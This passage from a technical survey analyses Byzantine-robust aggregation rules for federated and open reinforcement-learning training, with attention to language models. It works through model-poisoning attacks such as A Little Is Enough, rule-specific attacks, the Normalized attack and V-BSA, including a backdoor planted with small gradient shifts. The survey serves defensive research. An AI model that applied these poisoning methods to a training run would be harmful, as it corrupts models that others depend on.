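| Bulyan | n ≥ 4f + 3 | 4 | n²d | Order σ/√d in each parameter | Not comparable |
| Centred clipping | f ≤ n/10 | 2 | nd per pass | Squared error ≤ C(f/n)ρ² | Outside the proof |

The last column is a poor basis for ranking the rules, because it lists upper bounds that may be far above the true worst case. For seven workers with two Byzantine, the bound for Krum is 9.7, while in the example the ratio of its squared error (0.02) to the honest spread (0.06) was one third. Bareilles and colleagues also showed that earlier bounds described as tight were not. A modest κ doesn't remove the problem of dimension either, because the spread it multiplies is a total over all d parameters.

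### Why half is the limit, and why some error remains below it

Suppose ten of twenty workers send 0 and the other ten send 1. The trainer receives the same twenty numbers whichever group is honest, so any rule that gives the right answer in one case gives the wrong answer in the other. Attackers who control more than half of the workers can imitate an honest majority.

Only outside information can break the tie. For instance, the trainer might generate a few rollouts itself and favour the updates that agree with its own gradient. This is often impossible in federated learning because the server has no suitable data, but the trainer in an open run with public prompts could do it with some extra generation.

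Even below one half, some error is unavoidable. Now let sixteen workers send 0 and four send 1. If the four are Byzantine, the honest workers agree perfectly, and a rule with a finite κ must return exactly 0. But perhaps four of the workers who sent 0 are Byzantine. In that case the honest updates are twelve zeros and four ones, which average 0.25. Returning 0 then leaves a squared error of 0.0625, a third of the honest spread of 0.1875. The same construction works for any n and f, and it shows that κ can never be lower than

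$$\frac{f}{n-2f}$$

The Byzantine workers in the second case sent numbers that an honest worker might well have sent, so a better outlier test would not find them. When B is 0, the same fraction multiplies G² in Allouah and colleagues' limit for a whole training run.

### Mixing updates before aggregating them

The remaining error grows with the spread of the honest updates, so one remedy is to reduce that spread before applying a rule. Bucketing shuffles the workers into groups of s, averages each group, and applies the rule to the averages. This divides the variance of independent honest updates by s and also mixes workers with different data. But one Byzantine worker corrupts the average of its whole bucket. With four Byzantine workers out of twenty, buckets of two can raise the Byzantine share from 20% to 40%. Buckets of three leave only seven buckets, and the attackers could control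 four of them, a majority.

Nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah and colleagues introduced, chooses the groups by distance. It replaces each update by the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself:

$$y_k=\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in N_k}x_i$$

In the seven-worker example, each honest update becomes (1, 1) and both Byzantine updates become (−1.86, −1.86). The coordinate-wise median is then (1, 1), which is exactly right. If the Byzantine updates were closer to the honest ones, they would be included in the honest workers' averages, and the improvement would be smaller.

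Chen, Zhang and Huang quote a bound for the mixed version of any rule, in terms of the rule's original coefficient:

$$\kappa'\le\frac{8f(\kappa+1)}{n-f}$$

With one Byzantine worker in a hundred, Krum's coefficient is at least 0.98 without mixing and at most 0.56 with it. With four in twenty, the upper bound is 17.5 with mixing, which is worse than the 7.8 without it. The proof therefore shows a benefit only when the Byzantine share is below roughly a tenth. The lower limit of f/(n − 2f) applies to every aggregation rule, including those with a mixing stage.

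Finding the nearest neighbours takes about n²d operations, compared with nd for bucketing. Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025), in *PRODIGY*, judge that the extra computation gives more robustness. Their rule also penalises excessive similarity. Colluding workers can send nearly identical updates, which a rule like Krum favours, while honest workers with different data rarely send updates so alike. The rule therefore excludes each worker's f − 1 nearest neighbours when measuring closeness, and lowers the weight of updates from unusually uniform neighbourhoods.

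### Misjudging the number of Byzantine workers

Most of these rules need a value for f, which nobody knows in an open run. Chen, Zhang and Huang worked out what happens when the organiser's assumed value, f̂, is wrong.

If f̂ is too low, the error can be arbitrarily large. In the seven-worker example, a trimmed mean that drops only one value from each end leaves an attacker's −5 in both lists and returns (−0.24, −0.26), which points the wrong way. If f̂ is too high, the rule still works, but the lowest coefficient that any rule can guarantee rises to

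$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}$$

With sixteen workers and four Byzantine, this is 0.5 for the correct estimate and 1.4 for an estimate of seven.

One experiment tested the trimmed mean on image classification with sixteen workers, where the Byzantine workers sent random noise. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and random guessing would score 10%.

| Assumed f̂ | None Byzantine, similar data | None Byzantine, very different data | Four Byzantine, similar data | Four Byzantine, very different data |
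|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2 | 65.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 78.3 | 51.9 | 25.7 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 77.9 | 48.5 | 75.8 | 54.6 |
| 7 | 77.9 | 43.4 | 74.0 | 43.7 |

Assuming three attackers when there were four ruined the model. Assuming seven when there were none lowered the score by only about two points if the workers had similar data, but by 22 points if their data differed greatly. An organiser who draws every worker's prompts from one pool, as INTELLECT-2 did, can therefore overestimate the number of attackers with little loss. The coordinate-wise median does not use f̂, but it is equivalent to trimming as much as possible, so it always incurs the loss that comes with the most cautious estimate.

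### Whether better rules are needed

Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* that new rules are unnecessary. Their method, FoundationFL, builds one vector from the largest value of each parameter across the n updates and another from the smallest. It scores each update by its distance to the nearer of these two vectors, adds n/2 copies of the highest-scoring update to the pool, and aggregates the enlarged pool with the existing median or trimmed mean. If the selected update is honest, a Byzantine share of 20% falls to about 13%.

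The method worked well on image and activity classification with a fifth of the workers malicious. Under an attack designed against the trimmed mean, it cut that rule's error rate on handwritten digits from 27% to 5%, the same as without an attack. On clothing images, which are harder to classify, the error rate fell from 47% to 19%.

The theory supports the method less strongly than these results do. The convergence proof assumes that the server computes the extra updates from its own clean data, but the method copies a worker's update instead. The threat model also assumes that attackers cannot learn the extra updates, yet it lets them see every worker's update and the aggregation rule, from which they could compute the copies.

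The selection step can also pick a Byzantine update to copy. In the seven-worker example, the extremes are (1.2, 1.3) and (−7, −7). Each attacker is 2 away from the nearer extreme, while no honest worker is more than 0.64 away, so FoundationFL would copy an attacker's update. With three copies, half of the pool is Byzantine, and the median becomes (−2.1, −2.15), whereas the ordinary median was (0.9, 0.9). This does not contradict the reported results, because two attackers out of seven is more than the 20% in the main experiments, and two parameters are a poor model of millions. But adding copies can turn a safe answer into a harmful one, which is a reason to prefer the plain median or trimmed mean until FoundationFL has a proof that matches the actual algorithm.

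## What convergence guarantees cover in federated policy gradient methods

A robustness coefficient bounds the error of a single aggregation, but it does not guarantee that a whole training run succeeds. Most proofs about whole runs assume a fixed dataset, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy generates its own data, so each update changes the data that follows. Several papers have extended the theory to this case. They assume that workers send policy gradients, but a trainer that computes a separate gradient from each contributor's rollouts could use the same methods.

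### FedPG-BR

Fan and colleagues gave the first such guarantee, for a method called FedPG-BR. Write α for the Byzantine fraction f/n and b for the number of rollouts each worker generates per round. The method needs a number σ such that the gradient g from any single rollout lies within σ of the true gradient:

$$\lVert g(\tau\mid\theta)-\nabla J(\theta)\rVert\le\sigma$$

Honest updates then lie within 2σ of one another, and usually much closer because each is an average over b rollouts. A round has four steps.

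1. The server sends out the current parameters θ₀. Each honest worker generates b rollouts and returns their average gradient.
2. The server finds every update that has more than half of all the updates within a distance of 2σ√(V/b), where V = 2 ln(2n/δ) and δ is a small probability of failure. It averages these candidates and takes the candidate nearest to the average as its reference.
3. The server admits every update within the same distance of the reference. If that leaves fewer than (1 − α)n updates, it repeats the search and the test with a distance of 2σ. It then averages the admitted updates into one gradient, μ.
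4. The server takes a random number of training steps, b on average if it uses one rollout per step, with rollouts that it generates itself.

In the seven-worker example, every honest update is within 0.32 of the honest average, so σ could be 0.32 and the wider distance 0.64. Only the five honest updates are then candidates, worker E's update is the reference, and the filter returns exactly (1, 1).

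Fan and colleagues state that the wider test admits every honest update and that any Byzantine update it admits is within 3σ of the true gradient. This is not quite right, because the reference can be Byzantine. Suppose there is one parameter, the true gradient is 0 and σ = 1. Five honest workers send 1, a sixth sends −1, and four Byzantine workers send 3, 3, 3 and 1.5. All ten updates are candidates and their average is 1.45, so the reference is the Byzantine update of 1.5. The test then admits updates between −0.5 and 3.5, so it keeps all four Byzantine updates and rejects the honest update of −1. A distance of 4σ in the final test would keep every honest update, but it would also admit Byzantine updates farther from the true gradient. The error therefore probably affects the theorem's constants but not its general form.

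The server's own steps reduce noise. If θ_s is the policy after s of them, the server generates a rollout τ with θ_s and moves in the direction

$$v=g(\tau\mid\theta_s)-\omega(\tau)\,g(\tau\mid\theta_0)+\mu,\qquad \omega(\tau)=\frac{p(\tau\mid\theta_0)}{p(\tau\mid\theta_s)}$$

The first two terms estimate how much the gradient has changed since the round began. Both use the same rollout, so much of their noise cancels. The factor ω is the importance ratio of the whole rollout and corrects for sampling τ from θ_s instead of θ₀. Workers cannot tamper with these rollouts, but they do influence μ, which enters every step. The server generates about as many rollouts per round as one worker.

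For α below one half, Fan and colleagues proved that

$$\mathbb E\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2\le\frac{2\Psi(J^*-J_0)}{T\,b^{1/3}}+\frac{8\sigma^2}{(1-\alpha)^2nb}+\frac{96\,\alpha^2\sigma^2V}{(1-\alpha)^2b}$$

where T is the number of rounds, J₀ the starting policy's expected reward, J* the best possible one, and Ψ a constant that depends on how smooth the objective is. The gradient on the left is that of a policy picked at random from all the rounds. More rounds shrink the first term and more workers shrink the second. Only more rollouts per worker shrink the Byzantine term.

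The constants are large. With ten workers, three of them Byzantine, and 64 rollouts each, the Byzantine term is at least 6.1σ² and the sampling term is 0.03σ². A single honest rollout gives a squared error of at most σ², so the bound is uninformative at that batch size. The way the cost grows is more useful. To bring the expected squared gradient down to ε, each worker needs a number of rollouts of order

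$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^{5/3}n^{2/3}}+\frac{\alpha^{4/3}}{\varepsilon^{5/3}}$$

Without attackers, using eight times as many workers would cut the number of rollouts each one needs to a quarter. The second term of the bound does not depend on the number of workers, n, so adding workers stops helping much beyond about 1/α², where α is the fraction that are Byzantine. That is about 100 workers if 10% are Byzantine and 11 if 30% are.

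Fan and colleagues tested FedPG-BR on three simulated control tasks, with three Byzantine workers out of ten. The attackers sent random noise, acted at random, or reversed their gradients and multiplied them by 2.5. On HalfCheetah, in which a simulated robot learns to run, plain averaging under attack did worse than one worker training alone, while FedPG-BR did about as well as it had with ten honest workers. Attackers who knew the filter and aimed for a distance of 3σ did only slight damage. FedPG-BR degrades much more under two later attacks, the Normalized attack of Fang and colleagues and the V-BSA attack in Zheng and Chen's *When to Intervene?* (2026).

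The experiments also don't always meet the theorem's conditions. Fang and colleagues ran FedPG-BR on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, with 30 workers, 16 rollouts per worker and δ = 0.6, but the theorem would require δ to be at most 1/2,400.

### Removing the trusted server

Jordan, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence*, first improve the centralised method with ByzPG. It assumes a bound only on the average squared error of a rollout's gradient, so occasional extreme rollouts no longer violate the assumption. The server trains on its own rollouts at most steps and occasionally requests a large batch from the workers. Jordan and colleagues found that, for small corrections, the bias attackers introduce through aggregation outweighs the benefit of the extra data.

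DecByzPG removes the server, so every node aggregates for itself. A Byzantine node can send different gradients to different nodes, which would make the honest nodes' models drift apart. To prevent this, the nodes exchange parameters several times after each step in an agreement procedure. Each exchange halves the greatest distance between the models, so ten exchanges reduce it about a thousandfold. The procedure can shift the average model by at most a constant multiple of the initial distance between the models. The guarantee may leave out a few honest nodes.

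Agreement keeps the honest nodes on nearly the same model so that their gradients remain comparable, but it does not identify the attackers. It also lowers the tolerated fraction of Byzantine nodes from one half to one quarter. If a fixed share of nodes is Byzantine, the theorem requires on the order of 1/ε⁴ rollouts per node to reduce the size of the gradient to ε. A single machine running the ordinary algorithm needs the same order of rollouts, so the theorem guarantees a speed-up only if the Byzantine share falls as the network grows. The proof also assumes that a Byzantine node cannot corrupt the parameters it stores from one step to the next, which an open network cannot enforce.

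In tests on CartPole and LunarLander, a simulated moon landing, three of the thirteen nodes were Byzantine, the most that the theorem allows. DecByzPG did nearly as well as plain averaging without attackers, and better than one node alone. But the policies were tiny, and thirteen nodes training a 32-billion-parameter model would send 156 messages of 128 gigabytes in every exchange, or about 20 terabytes. Ten exchanges after a single training step would take about 200 terabytes.

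### What "global" requires

These theorems guarantee a small gradient, which means training has levelled off, perhaps at a poor policy. For example, a language model that never solves any of its training problems has a gradient of zero, even though better policies exist.

Ganesh, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries*, bound the distance from the best possible reward instead. In their method, Res-NHARPG, each worker sends a running average of its gradients, corrected with second derivatives as the policy changes. The server aggregates these and takes a step of preset length, so attackers can affect its direction but not its size. The method uses neither server rollouts nor importance ratios. After T steps,

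$$J^*-J(\theta_T)\le\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{bias}}}}{1-\gamma}+O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{n}}+\lambda\sqrt{\ln(nT)}\right)\right)$$

Here γ is the factor that discounts a reward for each further step, and λ is the aggregation rule's largest possible error divided by the greatest distance between any two honest updates.

The result depends on two properties of the policy class. First, the class must be rich enough to express good policies. ε_bias measures how far it falls short, and the bound never goes below the term containing ε_bias. Ganesh and colleagues cite work showing that ε_bias is very small for large neural networks, so this condition is plausible for a language model.

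The second condition is that every small change to the parameters must change the policy's probabilities by at least some minimum amount. Formally, the eigenvalues of the policy's Fisher information matrix must stay above a positive constant. This rules out flat regions where the gradient vanishes at a poor policy. Language models do not satisfy the condition, because doubling one of two matrices that the network multiplies together and halving the other leaves every probability unchanged. Even a table of softmax scores, the standard example with ε_bias = 0, fails it, because adding the same amount to every action's score does not change the probabilities.

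*On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) takes a different approach that requires every state to have some chance of being the starting state. A language model would need some chance of starting from every possible partial answer. The requirement no longer applies if the objective also rewards randomness.

Ganesh and colleagues also describe the trimmed mean as optimal, with a speed-up proportional to n while f is no more than about √n. Ignoring logarithms, the number of rollouts per worker grows as 1/n + λ², and for the trimmed mean

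$$\lambda=\frac{f}{n-f}\min\!\left(\sqrt d,\;2\sqrt{n-f}\right)$$

The claim of optimality treats the last factor as a constant, which is reasonable only for models with few parameters. For a large model with 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, λ² is 4.4 and 1/n is 0.01, so a speed-up is no longer guaranteed. Minimum-diameter averaging, which averages the n − f updates that lie closest together, has a λ² of 0.05, but an exhaustive search for those updates would have to compare about 17 trillion subsets.

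Ganesh and colleagues tested six aggregation rules with three Byzantine workers out of ten. All six reached the maximum score on CartPole, but on a harder balancing task, only minimum-diameter averaging did so under every attack.

For problems small enough to fit in a table, newer results are tighter. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, study Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action in each state. Workers average all their samples against a frozen copy of the table before sending anything, which reduces the honest noise. With T samples per worker, the error is roughly of order

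$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt T}$$

apart from a factor for rarely visited states. Again the Byzantine term dominates beyond about 1/α² workers, but it disappears as each worker collects more data. Maity and Mitra also proved that no method can avoid an error of order α/√T, even if the server sees the raw rewards. Sending rollouts instead of updates therefore doesn't remove this limit if attackers can falsify rewards. Recomputing the rewards takes away that option, so the proof does not cover a run that does so.

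### Separate policies that vote

In *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Fang and colleagues instead limit the damage by dividing workers into K separate groups, using a hash of their IDs. Each group trains its own policy with any aggregation rule. When the system is in use, every policy chooses an action and the system takes the majority choice. If actions are continuous quantities, such as forces, it takes their geometric median.

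The certificate follows from counting votes. Suppose that without an attack, action x would get v_x votes and the runner-up y would get v_y. Each malicious worker belongs to one group, so f of them can corrupt at most f policies. At worst, each corrupted policy switches its vote from x to y, which reduces the margin by two. Action x therefore still wins if

$$v_x-f>v_y+f,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad f<\frac{v_x-v_y}{2}$$

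A tie is also safe if the tie-breaking rule favours x. With five groups, a unanimous vote withstands two malicious workers, a vote of 4 to 1 withstands one, and a vote of 3 to 2 withstands none. These results hold without any assumptions about gradients or the environment.

However, the certificate covers at most two attackers in the main experiments, which had nine malicious workers out of 30, split into five groups. A random group of six has only a 9% chance of containing no attacker. Covering all nine would require a unanimous vote of at least 18 groups, most of which would have only one or two workers.

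The ensemble nevertheless did well. When malicious workers acted at random, the trimmed mean scored 153 out of 1,000 on a pendulum task with a single policy and 1,000 with the ensemble. Plain averaging remained vulnerable even inside the ensemble, which suggests that the robust rules within the groups provided much of the protection. Zheng and Chen later degraded a five-group ensemble by placing two attackers in every group of six, well beyond what the certificate covers.

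Each worker does no more work per round, since it serves only one group, but each policy learns from a fifth of the data. Under FedPG-BR's scaling without attackers, going from 30 workers to six means each worker needs about three times as many rollouts to reach the same gradient. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the trainer would store about 2.6 terabytes of training state instead of 512 gigabytes. Running the ensemble would take five times the computation per token and about 320 gigabytes of memory for the weights.

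Voting also works poorly for text. The certificate covers one action at a time, which for a language model means one token. If 99% of the votes in a 5,000-token answer had a sufficient margin, about 50 tokens would still be unprotected, and changing one of them changes the text that all later votes depend on. Honest policies may also split their votes between equally good wordings.

### Which assumptions hold for a language model

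An organiser who trains a language model on strangers' rollouts can provide a common environment and an honest server, but the other assumptions either fail or can't be checked.

| Assumption | FedPG-BR | ByzPG and DecByzPG | Res-NHARPG | Vote certificate | Open run with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common environment | Needed | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Holds if prompts come from one pool |
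| Bounded gradient noise | For every rollout, with σ known | On average | On average | Not needed | No useful bound |
| Bounded importance ratios | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | Fails for long rollouts |
| Known Byzantine fraction | Needed | Depends on the aggregation rule | Depends on the aggregation rule | Needed to tell whether it applies | Unknown |
| Honest server | Needed | ByzPG only | Needed | Needed | Holds if the organiser runs the trainer |

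The guarantees require a common environment, in which all workers face the same distribution of tasks and the same reward function. *Asynchronous Policy Gradient Aggregation for Efficient Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) associates this case with open data. INTELLECT-2's seeded prompts meet the requirement. Fed-GRPO does not, because each worker had problems of a different difficulty.

Some recent theorems, including the one in *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still assume a bound σ on the gradient error of every rollout. GRPO's advantages are bounded, so its gradients are finite for any given model, but their noise varies a great deal. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on this noise, and the bound rises as a prompt's reward variance falls. Other things being equal, it is 4.3 times higher for a problem the policy solves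 one time in sixteen than for one it solves half the time. *VCRL* (2025) reports frequent large swings in the size of GRPO's gradient on 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. A σ large enough to cover these swings would admit large malicious updates the rest of the time.

A filter could instead adapt its threshold to the measured distances between gradients, as the one in *Selfish Cooperation Towards Low-Altitude Economy* (2026) does. In a simulation, that filter found the correct number of honest nodes, three out of five. If the measurements include the attackers' gradients, though, attackers may be able to widen the threshold.

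**Bounded importance ratios.** The factor ω in FedPG-BR is a product of one ratio per token, and *VESPO* (2026) notes that the variance of such a product grows exponentially with sequence length. If the token ratios were independent with a variance of 0.001 each, their product over 5,000 tokens would have a variance of about 147. If each had a variance of 0.01, the variance of the product would be about 4 × 10²¹.

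Trainers therefore usually keep a separate ratio for each token and, as *PipelineRL* (2025) notes, truncate large ones. This keeps the variance manageable, but the proof uses a different correction. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) shows that token ratios correct the choice of each token but not the distribution of the text before it, which still comes from the older policy. The workers' rollouts have the same problem in an open run. The theorems assume that honest workers use the current policy, but INTELLECT-2's rollouts were at least two steps old.

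FedPG-BR assumes that the Byzantine fraction α is known and uses it to decide when to widen its test. Sybil identities make any estimate of α unreliable and also weaken the ensemble. If participants can create accounts freely and the hash function is public, one operator can keep creating accounts until it has some in three of the five groups, which gives it control of the vote.

INTELLECT-2's organiser ran the trainer, so the assumption of an honest server held for the organiser's own purposes. With public prompts, the trainer could also generate the rollouts that FedPG-BR and ByzPG require from the server. Ganesh and colleagues' privacy objection to a federated server needing its own data has little force when the prompts are public.

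## Attacks on aggregation rules by updates that look statistically normal

A robust aggregation rule has to accept honest updates, which differ from one another, so it will usually also accept a malicious update that differs from them no more than they differ from each other.

In the seven-worker example, the honest updates averaged (1, 1) and the two attackers sent (−5, −7) and (−7, −5). Suppose both attackers instead send the same update, chosen by starting at (1, 1) and moving towards zero until the distance to the farthest honest update equals the largest distance between any two honest updates, which is 0.61. This gives (0.78, 0.78). Krum now returns the attackers' update, because it has an identical copy and two honest updates close by. The median still returns (0.9, 0.9).

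An update that is 22% too short does little harm. But if every honest update lay five times as far from the average, the same procedure would give (−0.09, −0.09). Krum would still select it, and the model would move in the wrong direction.

### Why policy gradients leave more room

Policy gradients are noisy, especially when success is rare. Take a policy that answers one question rightly with probability p, for a reward of 1, and otherwise gets 0. If its only parameter is the log-odds of the right answer, the plain policy gradient averages p(1 − p). The standard deviation for one rollout, as a multiple of that average, is

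$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

For a worker that averages 32 rollouts, the standard deviation of the noise is 18% of the gradient when the success rate p is one half and 68% when p is one sixteenth. An attack that shifts the aggregate by 1.5 standard deviations removes about a quarter of the gradient in the first case and all of it in the second. Subtracting the average reward as a baseline only reduces the noise from 68% to 64% when p is one sixteenth. Without a baseline, the worker would need fifteen times as many rollouts to reduce it from 68% to 18%.

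Researchers have tested most of these attacks on image classification, which is easier to defend in this respect because every training image comes with the right label. In reinforcement learning, a failed rollout gives little indication of what would have succeeded.

### A shift of a few standard deviations

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, turned this room into a general attack. Earlier work mostly assumed that attackers make large changes and know what every other worker is sending. Here the attacker first trains its own workers honestly and uses their results to estimate the mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j of each parameter j. All its workers then send

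$$\mu_j+z\,\sigma_j$$

The choice of z depends on the worker counts. To control the median, the attackers' value must be the middle one, so some honest workers must happen to lie even farther out. With n workers, f of them Byzantine, the number needed is

$$s=\left\lfloor \frac n2+1\right\rfloor-f$$

Baruch and colleagues take the largest z for which Φ(z) < (n − s)/n, where Φ(z) is the share of the standard normal distribution that lies below z. In their example, 24 of 50 workers are Byzantine, so s = 26 − 24 = 2, (n − s)/n = 48/50 = 0.96, and z is 1.75.

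That formula sets z slightly too high. Only the 26 honest workers can have values beyond the false one, and 4% of 26 is about one worker, not two. One of the NeurIPS reviews of *A Little Is Enough* (2019) gives the condition as (n − f − s)/(n − f), which counts only honest workers. The limit is then 24/26 = 0.923, and z is about 1.43. With four Byzantine workers out of twenty, this version gives a z of only 0.16.

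In the experiments, 12 of the 51 workers were Byzantine. The corrected formula gives a shift of 0.36 standard deviations for these numbers, but the experiments used shifts of 1 and 1.5. These larger shifts still did damage, because attackers can move an aggregate without fully controlling it. Suppose that honest values are normally distributed and that the 12 attackers each send μ + 1.5σ.

- **Median.** Twelve extra values on one side move the middle by about 0.4σ. It would move just as far if the attackers sent 1,000σ.
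- **Trimmed mean.** Dropping the twelve largest values removes two or three honest ones, so two or three false ones survive. Dropping the twelve smallest removes only honest ones. The result is about 0.47σ too high.
- **Krum.** With d parameters, the squared distance between two honest updates is about 2dσ². A malicious update with z = 1 is equally far from each honest one, but it also has eleven copies at distance zero. Over the 37 neighbours that Krum counts, its score is about 52dσ², against 74dσ² for an honest update, so Krum selects it.

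Bulyan starts with Krum, so all twelve attackers may enter its selection of 27 updates, where they make up 44%.

The plain mean moves by only 0.35σ, less than the median or the trimmed mean, and it also did best in the experiments. On small colour images, with 20% of workers Byzantine and z = 1, accuracy fell from 59.6%, in relative terms, by about two-thirds under Krum, 52% under Bulyan, 45% under a trimmed mean that keeps the values nearest the median, and 28% under plain averaging. Averaging is still not a sensible defence because, as Baruch and colleagues point out, an attacker could use one worker to break the average with an extreme value and the rest for the subtler attack.

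Harder tasks were more vulnerable. When every worker shifted its parameters by one standard deviation, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 82.4% on handwritten digits and from 59.6% to 20.9% on the colour images. Baruch and colleagues attribute the larger drop to greater disagreement between honest workers on the harder task, which suggests that reinforcement learning may also be vulnerable.

Much smaller shifts can plant a backdoor, a hidden response to some trigger. With shifts limited to 0.2σ, the attackers taught the digit classifier to read any image with a bright square in one corner as a zero. The backdoor worked on at least 99.9% of marked images under all three robust rules, while ordinary accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. An organiser who watched only the average score would probably not notice.

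Another NeurIPS reviewer objects that the paper does not state whether the attackers in the experiments knew the honest workers' data. This hardly matters in an open run, because a contributor has the current weights and can usually obtain similar prompts. It can therefore compute as many honest gradients as its compute allows and estimate μ and σ from them.

### Attacks fitted to the rule

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, designed attacks against specific aggregation rules. In each round, the attacker works out which way the aggregate would move without the attack, then searches for updates that push it as far as possible in the opposite direction. Against Krum, the attack raised a neural network's error rate on handwritten digits from 11% to 75%. Updates designed against one rule also damaged others to varying degrees,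 so keeping the rule secret gives only limited protection.

This is consistent with the proofs for the median and trimmed mean, which bound the order of the error but leave out constants. For example, an error of 100/√b has the same order as one of 1/√b.

The same paper tests a defence based on validation loss instead of distances. The server measures how each update affects the loss and removes the most harmful updates. This stopped attacks designed against the trimmed mean but not those designed against Krum. It would also take a lot of compute in reinforcement learning, because the server would have to generate new rollouts to measure the effect. If a model solves half its problems, detecting a drop of one percentage point in its success rate takes roughly 20,000 rollouts with the update and as many without it, while INTELLECT-2 used 4,096 for a whole training step.

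Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), reduced the attacker's search to one number, the size of the step in a chosen harmful direction. The attacker looks for the largest step that the defence will accept. An attacker that does not know the aggregation rule can use the distances between honest updates as the limit, as the two attackers did at the start of this section. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report that their attacks did at least 1.5 times as much damage as earlier ones.

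Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* that researchers do not fully understand how these attacks affect federated systems in production. An attacker would need 100,000 devices to control a tenth of a system with a million phones, but only three accounts to control a tenth of an open run with thirty contributors.

### Using momentum to shrink the spread

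An attacker can repeat the same small shift in every round, and the shifts add up. After 100 rounds, a shift of 0.35σ per round moves the model by 35σ. Over the same period, the random error in the average of 51 honest workers partly cancels and comes to about 1.4σ.

Worker momentum, the running average that Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, takes advantage of this difference. As the honest spread shrinks, an attacker who wants to stay inside it must shrink its shift too, to 23% of its original size when β = 0.9. In the seven-worker example, (0.78, 0.78) would become (0.95, 0.95).

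A β of 0.99 would cut the spread to 7%, but the average would cover roughly the last hundred rounds. The policy may have changed a lot in that time, so many of those gradients would be out of date. Momentum also does not reduce systematic differences between workers, such as those from different prompts.

### Changing the direction of the update

FedPG-BR, which filters policy gradients by their distance from a reference, withstood the earlier attacks. Fang and colleagues designed the Normalized attack to defeat it, and published the attack together with their voting ensemble. If a is the aggregate without the attack and â the aggregate with it, the attacker tries to maximise

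$$\left\lVert\frac{a}{\lVert a\rVert}-\frac{\hat a}{\lVert\hat a\rVert}\right\rVert$$

Dividing each vector by its length leaves only its direction. Changing (1, 1) to (3, 3) therefore scores zero here, although it moves the vector by 2.8, while changing it to (1, −1) moves it by 2 and turns it through a right angle. The attacker first searches for a harmful direction for its updates, then for the length that has the most effect. Because the score depends only on direction, limiting the length of the aggregate does not stop the attack.

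When 9 of 30 workers were malicious, FedPG-BR's score on CartPole fell from 500 to 101.4. It fell to 242.6 if the attacker saw only its own workers' updates. On LunarLander, the score with median aggregation fell from 219.3 to −33.3. The attack also worked when it began halfway through training. However, the attacker must know the aggregation rule, and Fang and colleagues offer no theory of when the attack succeeds.

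The voting ensemble kept a score of 500 on CartPole when each of its five groups used FedPG-BR. Even with 40% of workers malicious, its scores with robust rules were close to those of plain averaging without an attack. This is good evidence that the ensemble withstands the tested attacks, but they all targeted the updates or the training data rather than the vote.

### V-BSA and the choice of moment

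Zheng and Chen's Viability-constrained Behavioral Steering Attack (V-BSA), published in October 2026, did affect the vote. A malicious worker computes an honest update and adds a push towards one fixed action, but only for states in which the policy is nearly undecided. On LunarLander, these were about 5.7% of the states visited. The worker then rescales the result to the length of its honest update and keeps each parameter within a range based on its own past updates. The attack needs no information about the other workers or the server's rule.

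The experiments used 30 workers, ten of them malicious. In the ensemble tests, each of the five groups had two malicious workers. The table gives the average loss of return, so a negative number means the attacked runs scored higher. A good score is at least 200 on LunarLander and 500 on CartPole. On Acrobot, in which a two-link arm must swing its tip above a line, scores range from −500 to 0.

| Rule | Policies | LunarLander | Acrobot | CartPole |
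|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | Ensemble | 79.90 | 120.50 | 3.00 |
| FedPG-BR | Ensemble | 218.75 | 194.80 | 110.63 |
| Median | Ensemble | 175.83 | 151.17 | 8.80 |
| Trimmed mean | Ensemble | 173.96 | 323.97 | 66.40 |
| Plain mean | Single | −57.19 | 351.17 | 1.63 |
| FedPG-BR | Single | 288.01 | 70.63 | 114.27 |
| Median | Single | 434.35 | 284.87 | 42.80 |
| Trimmed mean | Single | 193.38 | 312.97 | 5.87 |

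The attack did a lot of damage on LunarLander and Acrobot but often very little on CartPole. With a single policy and plain averaging on LunarLander, however, the attacked run scored higher than the unattacked one in all three pairs. Zheng and Chen treat this as a limit of the attack.

In the worst ensemble run on LunarLander, the attack worked largely by producing ties, so the attackers did not have to take over three of the five policies. The two leading actions tied in 38% of decisions, up from 8% without the attack. In one decision during a descent, two policies voted to fire the main engine, two voted to do nothing and one voted to fire a side engine. The tie-breaking rule selected the do-nothing action, and the lander later crashed.

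The trimmed mean's guarantee did not apply to its results in the table, because it dropped fewer values from each end than there were attackers. It dropped five from each end with ten malicious workers, and in the ensemble it dropped one from each end with two attackers in each group. On CartPole, the figure of 110.63 in the table comes from a version in which all attackers pushed towards the same action. When the groups had alternating targets, as on the other tasks, the three losses were 164.9, 0 and 0, an average of 55.

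The evidence that attacking in undecided states does more damage is also weak. With FedPG-BR in the ensemble on LunarLander, V-BSA, which chooses undecided states, lowered the score by an average of 219 points, compared with 116 for choosing states at random and 27 for interfering in every state. But random choice did more damage than V-BSA in one of the three runs. V-BSA's three losses were 148, 137 and 371, which give a standard 95% confidence interval for the mean of about −110 to 550. All but one of the 24 average losses in the table are positive, so the attack clearly has an effect, but three runs per setting are too few for fine comparisons between rules.

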